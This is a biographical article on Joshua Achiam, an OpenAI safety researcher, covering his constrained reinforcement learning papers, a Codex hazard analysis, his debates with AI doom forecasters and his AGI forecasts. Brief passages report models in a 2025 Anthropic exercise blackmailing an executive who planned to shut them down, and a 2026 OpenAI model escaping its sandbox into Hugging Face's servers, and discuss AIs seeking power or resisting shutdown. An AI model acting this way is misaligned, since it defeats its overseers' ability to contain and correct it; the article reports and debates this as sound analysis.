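# Joshua Achiam: critic of AI doom forecasts and OpenAI's head of mission alignment

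## Who Joshua Achiam is and what his safety research did

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who spent nine years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He first worked on technical methods for keeping machine learning systems within limits, later led a small team responsible for holding the company to its stated mission, and finally served as its "chief futurist". He publicly attacked the most pessimistic forecasts of AI catastrophe, which set him against many of the people most worried about AI.

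Achiam studied physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida. In a February 2026 talk, transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he recalled that he had wanted to work on faster-than-light space travel and turned to AI around 2013 because it might help solve problems that hard. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a doctorate, joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017 and stayed on as a research scientist. Pieter Abbeel and Shankar Sastry supervised his PhD, which he finished in 2021, according to the *About Me* page of his personal website, Just Josh. On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the seven-person team in early 2026, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported, and Achiam became chief futurist in February. On 8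 July he announced that he would leave on the 24th, a date given in Qin Sheng's Chinese news report *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (2026). By mid-August Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among a series of departures from the company's safety and alignment teams.

The arguments around Achiam use several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though there is no agreed threshold. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, whereas "mission alignment" is OpenAI's own term for work on keeping the company true to its mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Much of the early concern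 about x-risk from AI developed in two overlapping communities, the effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalists, who gathered online around the study of clear reasoning. "Doomer" is a usually pejorative word for someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam's research was in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Trial and error is a bad way to learn near people, since a factory robot may flail about before it learns to assemble anything. Researchers call this the problem of safe exploration. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held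 and colleagues, 2017) showed how sensitive the results can be to that choice. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot left the zone very often to earn more reward. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

Their alternative keeps reward and cost in separate accounts. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In slightly simplified notation, let J(π) be the total reward that the policy can expect to earn and C(π) the total cost it can expect to incur, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The designer sets a limit d, and the problem becomes:

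maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The trouble is that nobody knows C(π) for a new policy until the agent has tried it, and trying it may be the dangerous part. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) gets round this by moving in small steps. At step k the agent runs its current policy πₖ. From that experience the algorithm estimates, for each action a in each state s, a reward advantage A(s, a), meaning how much more reward the action brings than πₖ would bring on average from the same state. It also estimates a cost advantage B(s, a), the same quantity for cost. The next policy is the solution of:

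maximise E[A(s, a)]
subject to C(πₖ) + E[B(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

Here E is an average over the states that the current policy πₖ visits, with actions drawn from the candidate policy π. The left side of the second line therefore estimates the candidate's cost without running it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. It measures how far the candidate's action probabilities have moved from the current ones, and δ limits that move because the estimate is reliable only close to πₖ.

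A forecast can be wrong, so the new policy may still break the limit. The paper's safety theorem bounds by how much:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The symbol ε stands for the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Smaller steps reduce the possible breach, but the guarantee is still loose. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, and the working version of the algorithm adds further approximations. To limit the effect of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues added a check that shortens any step whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, a recovery step after a bad update that serves only to reduce cost, and an extra cost for states from which a learned model predicts trouble.

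The evidence for CPO therefore came mostly from experiments. The team trained a simple moving point, the four-legged "ant" and a simulated humanoid on the circle task. They also trained the point and the ant to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every experiment. The team compared it with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the penalty gradually during training. That method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it earlier, when a robot learning in the real world could already do damage. Achiam listed only Berkeley as his affiliation on this paper.

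### Spinning Up and Safety Gym

His next well-known piece of work at OpenAI was *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free introductory course on reinforcement learning with neural networks, released on 8 November 2018. It has a primer on the theory, an essay on how to become a researcher, a reading list, exercises, and short standalone versions of six standard algorithms that follow textbook pseudocode as closely as possible. OpenAI said it made the course because people kept asking how to start contributing to AI safety. It used the material in its Scholars and Fellows training programmes and planned a workshop with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. An update in January 2020 added versions for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and the course has since gone into maintenance mode.

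Papers on safe exploration had been testing their methods on different tasks, so nobody could compare them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2019 by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced a common set of tests for measuring progress, called Safety Gym. (Dario Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company.) Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each can try to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The hazards are danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot simply memorise a safe route. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments, and another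 nine without hazards let researchers check whether an agent can do the task at all.

By default, each time step in which the agent does something unsafe counts once toward a limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and in their experiments Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or one in forty.

They tested CPO against Lagrangian methods, a simpler family that includes the primal-dual rival from 2017. OpenAI's 2019 release post, *Safety Gym*, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Ordinary RL sets the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, crashing may still be profitable. A Lagrangian method sets the acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

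In an invented example, the cost limit is 25, policy A earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 60, and policy B earns 14 at a cost of 20. The method scores each policy as reward − λ × (cost − 25), where λ is the current penalty. At λ = 0.1, A scores 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 and B scores 14 + 0.5 = 14.5, so the agent chooses A, the unsafe policy. Since A's cost is above 25, the algorithm raises λ. At λ = 0.2, A scores 13 and B scores 15, so the agent switches to B. But B's cost is below the limit, so λ begins to fall, and once it drops below 0.15, A scores higher again. Lagrangian methods tend to swing back and forth in this way during training.

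CPO did badly, even though recalculating its penalty at every update should have given it an advantage. The table gives averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, scaled so that PPO, an ordinary RL algorithm with no constraint, scores 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which an agent exceeded the limit, and the target is zero.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate over all of training |
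|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept more than three quarters of the unconstrained reward, but also more than half of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but gave up most of the reward. No method worked on the four-legged Doggo robot. CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than that of PPO, which has no safety constraint, and the two Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and wrote that the result "contradicts" the 2017 paper. The comparison was imperfect because they left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that CPO had used in 2017, tuned each algorithm by hand, and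 ran each experiment only three times. Still, the gap is large. Achiam, a lead author of both papers, had published evidence against his own method, and OpenAI's post advertised the finding as "overturning a previous result in the field".

He then went to work on the method that had won. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the swinging fine as a problem in control engineering. The usual update reacts only to the accumulated error, the sum of past breaches. They added a term for the present breach and one for how fast the cost is changing, as a thermostat designer might, which damped the swings and set a new best result on Safety Gym. Achiam's dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tells the second half of its story in this order: CPO, the benchmark that found its limits, then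 the change of direction. (The first half concerns agents that explore out of something like curiosity when rewards are rare.)

Safe RL remains an active field in 2026. OpenAI's original Safety Gym code is now archived, according to *safety-gym* on the software directory SourcePulse, but *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) still uses its button and box-pushing tasks. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds directly on CPO.

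### Hazard analysis for code-writing models

By 2022, OpenAI's safety staff were worried about language models. The company had trained Codex, a model that writes computer code, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company assessed the dangers. Achiam was the third of the paper's five authors, after the two it lists as primary.

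The framework comes from safety engineering, which aerospace and weapons builders use to list what could go wrong and decide what to fix first. Engineers usually know roughly how a new machine might fail, but nobody knew this about language models, so Khlaaf and colleagues added a first step of testing what Codex could do. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables well enough but struggled with four or more. It could not write correct code for processes that run at the same time and share data.

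With that as a baseline, each hazard receives a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), on a scale adapted from a US Defense Department standard. The two ratings together determine the response, so a 1A or a 2B means stopping operations at once, while a 4E needs no review. The possibility that Codex might help hostile groups build weapons systems was rated 1E, because the model could manage only narrow tasks. Its tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs, classed as an alignment hazard, was rated 2B. Controls such as automatic code checking lowered that to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior management.

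A rating of this kind is only as good as the last test of the model, so the authors asked for continuous re-evaluation. The scale also gives one death and the death of everyone the same grade, because its top category covers death, permanent total disability and irreversible environmental damage. That was reasonable for a coding assistant in 2022, but arguments about x-risk depend on the difference. Achiam's public case against predictions of doom later included the belief that ordinary safety engineering would suffice.

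### What the research says about his views on AGI

The Safety Gym paper comes closest to that debate. Ray and colleagues named alignment as a central concern for advanced systems, "especially artificial general intelligence", and answered an objection from people who work on alignment. The objection is that constraints only move the alignment problem, because somebody has to write the cost function and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They replied that an agent could learn constraints from human feedback, as it can learn rewards, and that a list of prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than a list of goals. For example, "Do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They called this a conjecture, and none of their experiments tested it.

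Achiam was a safety specialist working explicitly with AGI in mind before he began arguing publicly with the pessimists. Looking back in the 2026 talk, when he held a senior post at the company, he said the prospect of very general AI in the near term had drawn him to safety research because the risks would be "quite substantial". The papers give no probability of extinction and do not discuss whether an AI might seek power or resist correction, so they don't indicate whether he thought human extinction was likely.

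## What he argued against predictions of AI doom

Achiam argued against the pessimists in one short essay and in years of posts on Twitter, now X. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected many of the posts and answered them in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, is a critic of Achiam's views and believes that advanced AI will go badly unless people work hard to make it go well. He chose posts about existential risk, which may not be typical of what Achiam wrote. Posts are good evidence of the reasons a person gave on a particular day but weaker evidence of settled belief, since people also post to joke, to provoke or because something has annoyed them.

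### Chaos theory or statistical mechanics

Achiam (2022) made his most general argument in *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, an essay he put on his website on 21 January 2022. In it, he tried to describe the disagreement underneath many of the field's quarrels. Some people think the future is chaotic, like the weather, so a tiny change now can make an enormous difference later. They believe humanity is in a short window that decides everything, and that a mistake would end all conscious life and joy for good. Others think the future works like a gas in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how matter behaves by averaging over vast numbers of particles. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the collisions average out and the pressure stays steady. On this view, many AI systems would arrive gradually, shocks would average out, and things would most likely be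 fine, provided that enough scientists took up safety, ethics and alignment.

Achiam described his outlook as about 10% chaos and 90% statistical mechanics, which is not the same as a 10% chance of doom. He doubted that anything people do today would much affect an AI civilisation that commands the energy of a galaxy. But he thought that careless people could "severely curtail human potential", and he wrote that it was still undecided whether the first camp was right.

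The comparison with a gas fits extinction poorly. Fluctuations in a gas average out because the gas still exists afterwards and can drift back, but extinction is permanent. The reassuring view therefore holds only if shocks large enough to cause extinction are very rare, and the two camps disagree about that. Achiam gave little reason to think such shocks are that rare, beyond his expectation that AI would come gradually and in many copies.

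### The thread of November 2022

Achiam (2022) was blunter later that year, in a 28-part thread on 12 November. He called existential risk real but said people greatly exaggerated the chance of an AGI killing everyone to achieve its own goals. He introduced himself as an "overly charitable half-insider". He had friends among the rationalists and effective altruists and owned a signed copy of the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the rationalist community and is the best-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Achiam had mostly avoided criticising these communities in public, but he would no longer tolerate what he considered terrible risk estimates.

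A common argument for extinction is that an AGI with almost any aim would want to stop people from switching it off, and that killing them would do the job. Achiam answered that the AGI could simply make people so happy that they wanted to help it. He turned to physics again. Natural processes tend to settle into low-energy states, so one should expect "lotus-eater instrumentality" before "ultramurder instrumentality". (The lotus-eaters of the *Odyssey* live in drugged contentment.)

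This is a better argument against predictions of mass killing than against x-risk. If an AI kept people blissful so that they never interfered with it, humanity might survive but permanently lose its potential, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Achiam partly acknowledged this when he complained that people treat x-risk as a yes-or-no matter, even though one person's catastrophe might be another's "glorious utopia". He also did not explain why an AI powerful enough to ignore people would keep pleasing them.

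Achiam thought the field underrated accidents. A helpful, well-aligned AGI might help people do something lethal because they asked for it without knowing the danger. He argued that the AI could not warn them if each group of users showed it only part of the picture. Mowshowitz thought this was obviously possible, and said he would happily accept a world in which the remaining danger was of that kind.

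In the thread, Achiam said that the high estimates of near-term doom came from a culture of wild speculation, shaped by anxiety, which punished anyone whose estimates were too low. He said that people who could have argued back lacked the time or the standing to write the long, jargon-filled papers that the community expected. He thought the forecasts would not be tested for a decade or so, and that in the meantime outsiders who noticed the bad reasoning would discount everyone in the field, including those warning of real risks.

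That may explain why a community holds a belief, but it cannot show that the belief is false. A critic could just as easily attribute an OpenAI employee's optimism to his employer. But David Krueger, an academic researcher in AI safety, wrote the next day that the thread made many good points that people in the field underappreciated, though he had "several significant disagreements" (Krueger, 2022).

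### Would an AI want power?

Most extinction scenarios rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would all seek power, resources and survival, because these help with almost any goal. On 9 March 2023 Achiam questioned this claim with an argument about how to count goals.

Any goal of the form "make X true" can be lengthened to "make X true by means of the actions Y". For example, "find a cure for this disease" becomes "find a cure by running these tests, in this order, on these machines". The short goal gives an AI a reason to get more machines, but the long one doesn't, because a cure found on extra machines would not count. Every short goal has many long versions, so perhaps most possible goals are harmless. The dangerous ones might even have measure zero, meaning that a goal drawn at random would have zero probability of being dangerous. In that case,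 an AI whose goals came out slightly wrong would almost surely not seek power. Achiam left open whether this was true. He said "WE DON'T KNOW", and that alignment researchers had turned an open question into a "shibboleth", something one must affirm to belong.

Mowshowitz granted that enough restrictions on the means would remove the incentive. But he found it absurd that dangerous goals would have measure zero among the goals people might want to give an AI. He argued that people spend most of their lives on things they want only as steps towards something else, and that any big project requires such steps. He accepted that nobody could prove this either way, but said it would "blow my mind" if highly capable AIs had good use for power and almost never sought it.

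Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, because training does not pick goals at random from all the goals one could write down. People use AI largely for tasks whose steps they cannot list in advance, which pushes developers towards the short kind of goal. But Achiam was right that the question needs evidence.

Some later evidence comes from a well-known 2025 exercise in which Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. The models could learn from it that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many tried to blackmail him. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give them something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people", a remark that Simon Willison (2026) reposted. An exercise designed to provoke blackmail can show that models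 are capable of it, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do such things unprovoked.

A real break-in followed in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz passed on a reporter's notes in which Sam Altman said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model. Whatever its goal, the model took access that nobody had given it. The two cases make the measure-zero possibility very hard to believe for models as companies now train them, since events with zero probability should not keep happening. How common such behaviour will be is still unknown.

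### Power that people hand over

In many scenarios AI takes power by stealth or force, but Achiam wrote on 28 April 2023 that "it won't have to take what it is given freely". He argued that companies want AI to handle ever more complicated decisions with little or no human oversight, so any safety plan that relies on keeping AI away from power and resources is "dead on arrival".

He wanted researchers to study the decisions that AI would actually make. They would need to work out how to stop it from taking financial risks that could wipe everyone out, how to limit what it spends on its own computing and retraining, and how to keep it from putting "a political thumb on the scale". For every field, he said, people would have to build data sets and safety constraints that could serve as training objectives. This is close to his research on constrained reinforcement learning, but applied to banks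 and governments instead of robots.

Mowshowitz agreed about the market but thought it made matters worse, because customers want general-purpose agents that take vague instructions and advance their owners' interests, and anyone who won't delegate to them falls behind those who will. He did not see how a plan built on well-specified tasks could survive that pressure.

The entrepreneur Joshua Browder gave AutoGPT, a program that let a language model act on its own, access to his bank account and email, and reported that he was $217.85 better off. Achiam said that cases like this were one of his reasons for thinking x-risk from a competition over resources was low, because there was no competition and everything was ready for "enthusiastic collaboration". He still thought that accidents or "human evil" might plausibly cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, however, saw the competition starting.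 He argued that if everyone sends out an agent to get resources, the agents compete with one another, and if they all cooperate instead, it is hard to see how that differs from AIs taking control together. Achiam was thinking of competition between people and AIs, while Mowshowitz was thinking of competition between AIs acting for different people, which can happen even when those people willingly give the AIs access.

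### Ordinary engineering and human values

Achiam had already proposed a remedy on 14 March 2021, when he wrote that if AI adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He said people had to find hazards, rank them and explain the analysis clearly to others. He counted himself among "the x-risk people", but called their wholesale rejection of such methods one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. The following year he co-wrote a hazard analysis of Codex in an attempt to apply these methods.

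Mowshowitz thought these practices were necessary and better than what AI companies were doing, but nowhere near sufficient, except perhaps by making someone realise that they had to stop. Much depends on whether the dangers become apparent in time. Engineers learn from tests, near misses and crashes. If an AI behaves well during testing and badly afterwards, the hazard table will be wrong, and if the result is extinction, no one will be left to investigate it and improve the next design.

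In August 2023 Achiam said that the only film that correctly predicts the future of AI is *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. He took it to depict a world where "prosaic alignment", meaning alignment by ordinary machine learning methods, works well enough to avoid doom but leaves the AIs wanting to go their own way. One commenter cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the film to a story in which schoolchildren can buy atom bombs at the corner shop and life is otherwise normal. Mowshowitz similarly objected that the people in *Her* survive because a human writer needed a human story, and he feared that Achiam's optimism rested on the same kind of plotting.

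Achiam also wanted the field to say what it was aiming for. On December 31, 2022, he complained that almost nobody in AGI alignment thought it important to "actually write a damn specification". A year later he was pleased that people had started. In July 2023 he told alignment researchers, "from a place of love", that they put too little effort into understanding the range of human values. He said many of them lived unusual lives and rejected much of what those values have to offer. He expected them to answer that the first job was to stop AI from killing everyone, and he called that answer the "ultimate cop out". He asked whether they were protecting the human body, present-day politics, or people's freedom to change both. If it was freedom, he asked what kinds of influence by an AI would be legitimate, given that people's opinions depend so much on how they reached them.

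Mowshowitz replied that rationalists had treated this problem as central since Yudkowsky wrote about it at length in the late 2000s. Because they did not trust anyone to write down human values correctly, Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition," in which an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act where those wishes converge. Mowshowitz wanted to keep people alive and in control so that they could choose later. He argued that people could find out whether an AI can be made to reflect chosen values without first choosing those values.

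That answers most of Achiam's complaint, but not his point about influence. People might keep formal control while an AI can persuade them of anything. Anyone who wants humans to "stay in control" needs to explain which kinds of persuasion would take that control away.

### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

On 29 March 2023 *Time* published an essay by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted states to enforce the halt, as a last resort, by destroying data centres, even in countries that had not agreed to it, and to accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Achiam wrote the same day that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He said that such calls for extreme violence had no place in AI safety. He also said that Yudkowsky could not claim to have founded the alignment field, because he did not work in it, and that almost all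 of Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been wrong.

Richard Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI at the time, told Achiam that he was misreading how policy discussions work. Ngo said that everyone who wants the police to arrest lawbreakers supports violence in that sense, and that the same goes for treaties. He argued that by presenting a policy proposal as a call for individuals to act, Achiam was spreading the idea they both wanted to suppress. Achiam denied misunderstanding anything. He started to object that it was different to tell people that AI builders would kill their children and that violence was acceptable to stop it, but gave up mid-sentence.

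Ngo was right about the text. Yudkowsky had asked governments to act, and nothing in his proposal invited anyone to attack a researcher. But the comparison with the police is limited, because police enforce laws on people who live under them, while Yudkowsky would have had states bomb a country that never joined the treaty. States seldom go to war over treaties, even with countries that have joined them. A person could reasonably think the proposal reckless without calling it incitement to murder, but Achiam treated the two charges as one.

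Mowshowitz also disputed the claim about Yudkowsky's predictions. He asked two AI models to grade the predictions, and both leaned towards "mostly true". This is poor evidence, because a reader who asked one of the models about Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, got the same verdict.

### Against complacency

Achiam was also impatient with people who saw no danger. In April 2023 he challenged Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and the most famous researcher to dismiss x-risk. Achiam agreed with him that a hard takeoff, a jump to vastly superhuman AI within days or weeks, was very unlikely. But he said that declaring "that's utterly impossible!" was about the least "genre-savvy" thing anyone could do, since characters in disaster films say it just before the disaster. In the same post he wrote that AGI makes several kinds of x-risk more likely and that people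 should definitely reduce them. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" was probably true. Under this hypothesis, some future invention could destroy civilisation by default unless the world governs itself much better than it does now.

By 23 March 2024 he thought the debate had swung "a little too far" towards "everything is fine". He still called "total doomerism" baseless, but he found "unconcerned optimism" "jarring and indefensible", and worse when it rested on LeCun's authority. He also defended effective altruists against critics who said they neglected existential risk from AI, an accusation he found ridiculous.

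In June 2023 Achiam asked both sides to stop arguing for or against x-risk and to discuss how likely particular scenarios were, because nobody knows what will happen. Mowshowitz objected that this method favours the optimists, because any probability left over after people list the disasters they can imagine is counted as a good outcome. Much of their dispute is about the burden of proof, since Achiam wants reasons to expect catastrophe and Mowshowitz wants reasons to expect things to go well when people build something more capable than themselves.

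Mowshowitz had at first missed this side of Achiam. In early October 2024, soon after OpenAI put Achiam in charge of mission alignment, Mowshowitz told his readers that the company's new head of alignment had lectured effective altruists that misalignment risk was not real. He had both Achiam's title and his view wrong. Mowshowitz apologised a week later, admitting that his attempt to reach Achiam had failed and that he had not looked for Achiam's other posts. He then published the long analysis, after Achiam had checked a draft for major errors. He now concluded that Achiam "clearly believes that misalignment risk from AGI is real" but treats scenarios like Yudkowsky's as too implausible to matter. He still feared that this attitude would shut out the people with the strongest concerns.

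### What he argued in 2025 and 2026

In early October 2025 Achiam spoke at The Curve, an AI conference run by the Golden Gate Institute. *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age* (Achiam, 2025) contains the talk and the thread from that January on which he loosely based it. This time he complained that the world took AI too lightly. He expected it to upset the assumptions behind politics, markets and people's emotional dependence on one another. Change would show first in the prices of goods and labour, then in the strategies of companies and countries, and finally in philosophy, when people had to ask what their role was if machines could do everything they cared about. He said the century would be "turbulent" and that humanity might fail to get it right.

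In 2022 Achiam trusted large systems to absorb shocks, but in this thread he warned that AI would undermine many "seemingly-robust equilibria". He said the danger was that institutions would not keep up, and he didn't mention an AI turning on people.

He made a similar argument in June 2026, after the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so a company that wants to keep serving Americans has to know which of its users are American. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* (2026), Achiam was most concerned that people would end up having to prove their citizenship electronically to use software. He wrote that states already wanted to build digital firewalls and that this dispute could prompt many of them to start.

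Others drew different lessons from the affair. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, said that AI company leaders who believed AI was dangerous should have visibly acted like it. Ngo, Achiam's opponent in 2023, now made a complaint about the AI safety community similar to the one in Achiam's 2022 thread. He said the community had made "taking AGI seriously" a condition of being a good person, and that this way of thinking eventually shuts off people's imagination.

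When Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, he told his colleagues that some risks would come directly from AI and many others from fields of science and engineering that AI speeds up. He said that keeping humanity safe would take "extraordinary effort", but that this was no reason to turn away from progress. Mowshowitz called the message excellent as far as it went, but was disappointed that the most important existential risks were "ignored or downplayed".

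In August Achiam wrote that people worried about AI cyberweapons were "missing the point", because the real problem was that civilisation runs on badly written software full of undiscovered security flaws. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* (2026) quoted this alongside a remark by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who told sceptics that the evidence for serious alignment risk was now "extremely clear". Achiam had a point about the software, but much of it has been bad for decades, and AI makes the flaws far easier to find, both for attackers and for the people trying to fix them.

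## His AGI timelines and risk estimates, and how they have held up

Most of Achiam's best-known AGI forecasts come from his long thread of 12 November 2022, written eighteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it he called his timelines "short-ish" and made several more specific claims. In April 2023 he added one about hard takeoff. The table gives his wording and how each forecast stands in December 2026.

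| Date | Forecast | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2022 | AGI "within two decades" | Still open, and likely to be borne out early |
| 12 November 2022 | "things getting weird soon" | Too vague to score, though few people would dispute it |
| 12 November 2022 | "another decade to go" of groundwork | Still open, but probably too slow |
| 12 November 2022 | Models "about an order of magnitude better at general tasks every two years" | Too vague to score; too slow for 2026 if task length is the measure |
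| 12 November 2022 | No superintelligence "in the first week of a bootstrapping event" | Still open |
| 25 April 2023 | Hard takeoff "extremely unlikely and largely ruled out on physical grounds" | Still open |

In his remark about groundwork, Achiam compared AI research to pouring cement. He thought the field was about ten years into the job, and said a prediction he had made two years earlier still felt approximately right.

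His clearest miss that day was calling the timelines and probabilities he was hearing from others "way, way out of connection to reality". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* that by 2024 many people at OpenAI, including Altman, held such timelines. Achiam did not say exactly whose timelines he meant, but elsewhere in the thread he treated anything under ten years as short. By early 2026 he himself expected AGI by about 2028, less than six years after the thread.

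He did revisit a smaller prediction. In August 2022 he wrote that there was "no clear distinction" yet between alignment work and work that makes AI more capable, and that there might not be one for a year or two. In March 2024 he called this "still true". Mowshowitz thought people could mostly tell the two apart.

### Ten times better every two years

Achiam's growth forecast contains a rate, so one can compare it with measurements. If something grows tenfold in 24 months, its doubling time is:

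24 × log 2 / log 10 ≈ 7.2 months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. In METR's first data set, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). That is almost exactly the rate Achiam had given more than two years before METR published its chart.

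Progress has since become much faster. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace the horizon grows about a hundredfold in two years, rather than tenfold. The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

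But Achiam's "ten times better" has no unit, and he was not talking about task length. If one model gets 90% of the questions on a test right and its successor gets 99%, the successor is ten times better if we count mistakes and 1.1 times better if we count correct answers. METR's measure has a unit, but it covers mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels. Achiam wrote about "general tasks", for which there is no agreed scale.

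Pretraining loss, a third measure, makes the problem of units even clearer. It measures how badly a raw language model, before any further training, predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Using his data, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of options between which the model is still undecided, is the exponential of the loss, so it went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Neither rate looks like a tenfold improvement every two years, although task horizons were growing at least that fast.

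The jump in OpenAI's curve may reflect the company catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, as gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also noted that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. But the evidence of acceleration does not depend on OpenAI's curve, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found it in three of four capability measures by April. If task length is a fair stand-in for what Achiam meant, his rate described the years around his forecast very well but is much too slow for the present.

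### The first week and the physical limits

Achiam expected bottlenecks to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in many fields. He said this meant only that superintelligence would not arrive in the first week after AI began improving itself, not that it would take decades or never arrive.

Nobody has yet seen AI improve itself without human researchers, but AI already speeds up their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and it saw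 no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubling of the pace falls far short of a jump within a week, so Achiam's forecast has held up so far. His reason for it looks weaker, because METR looked for bottlenecks and did not find them.

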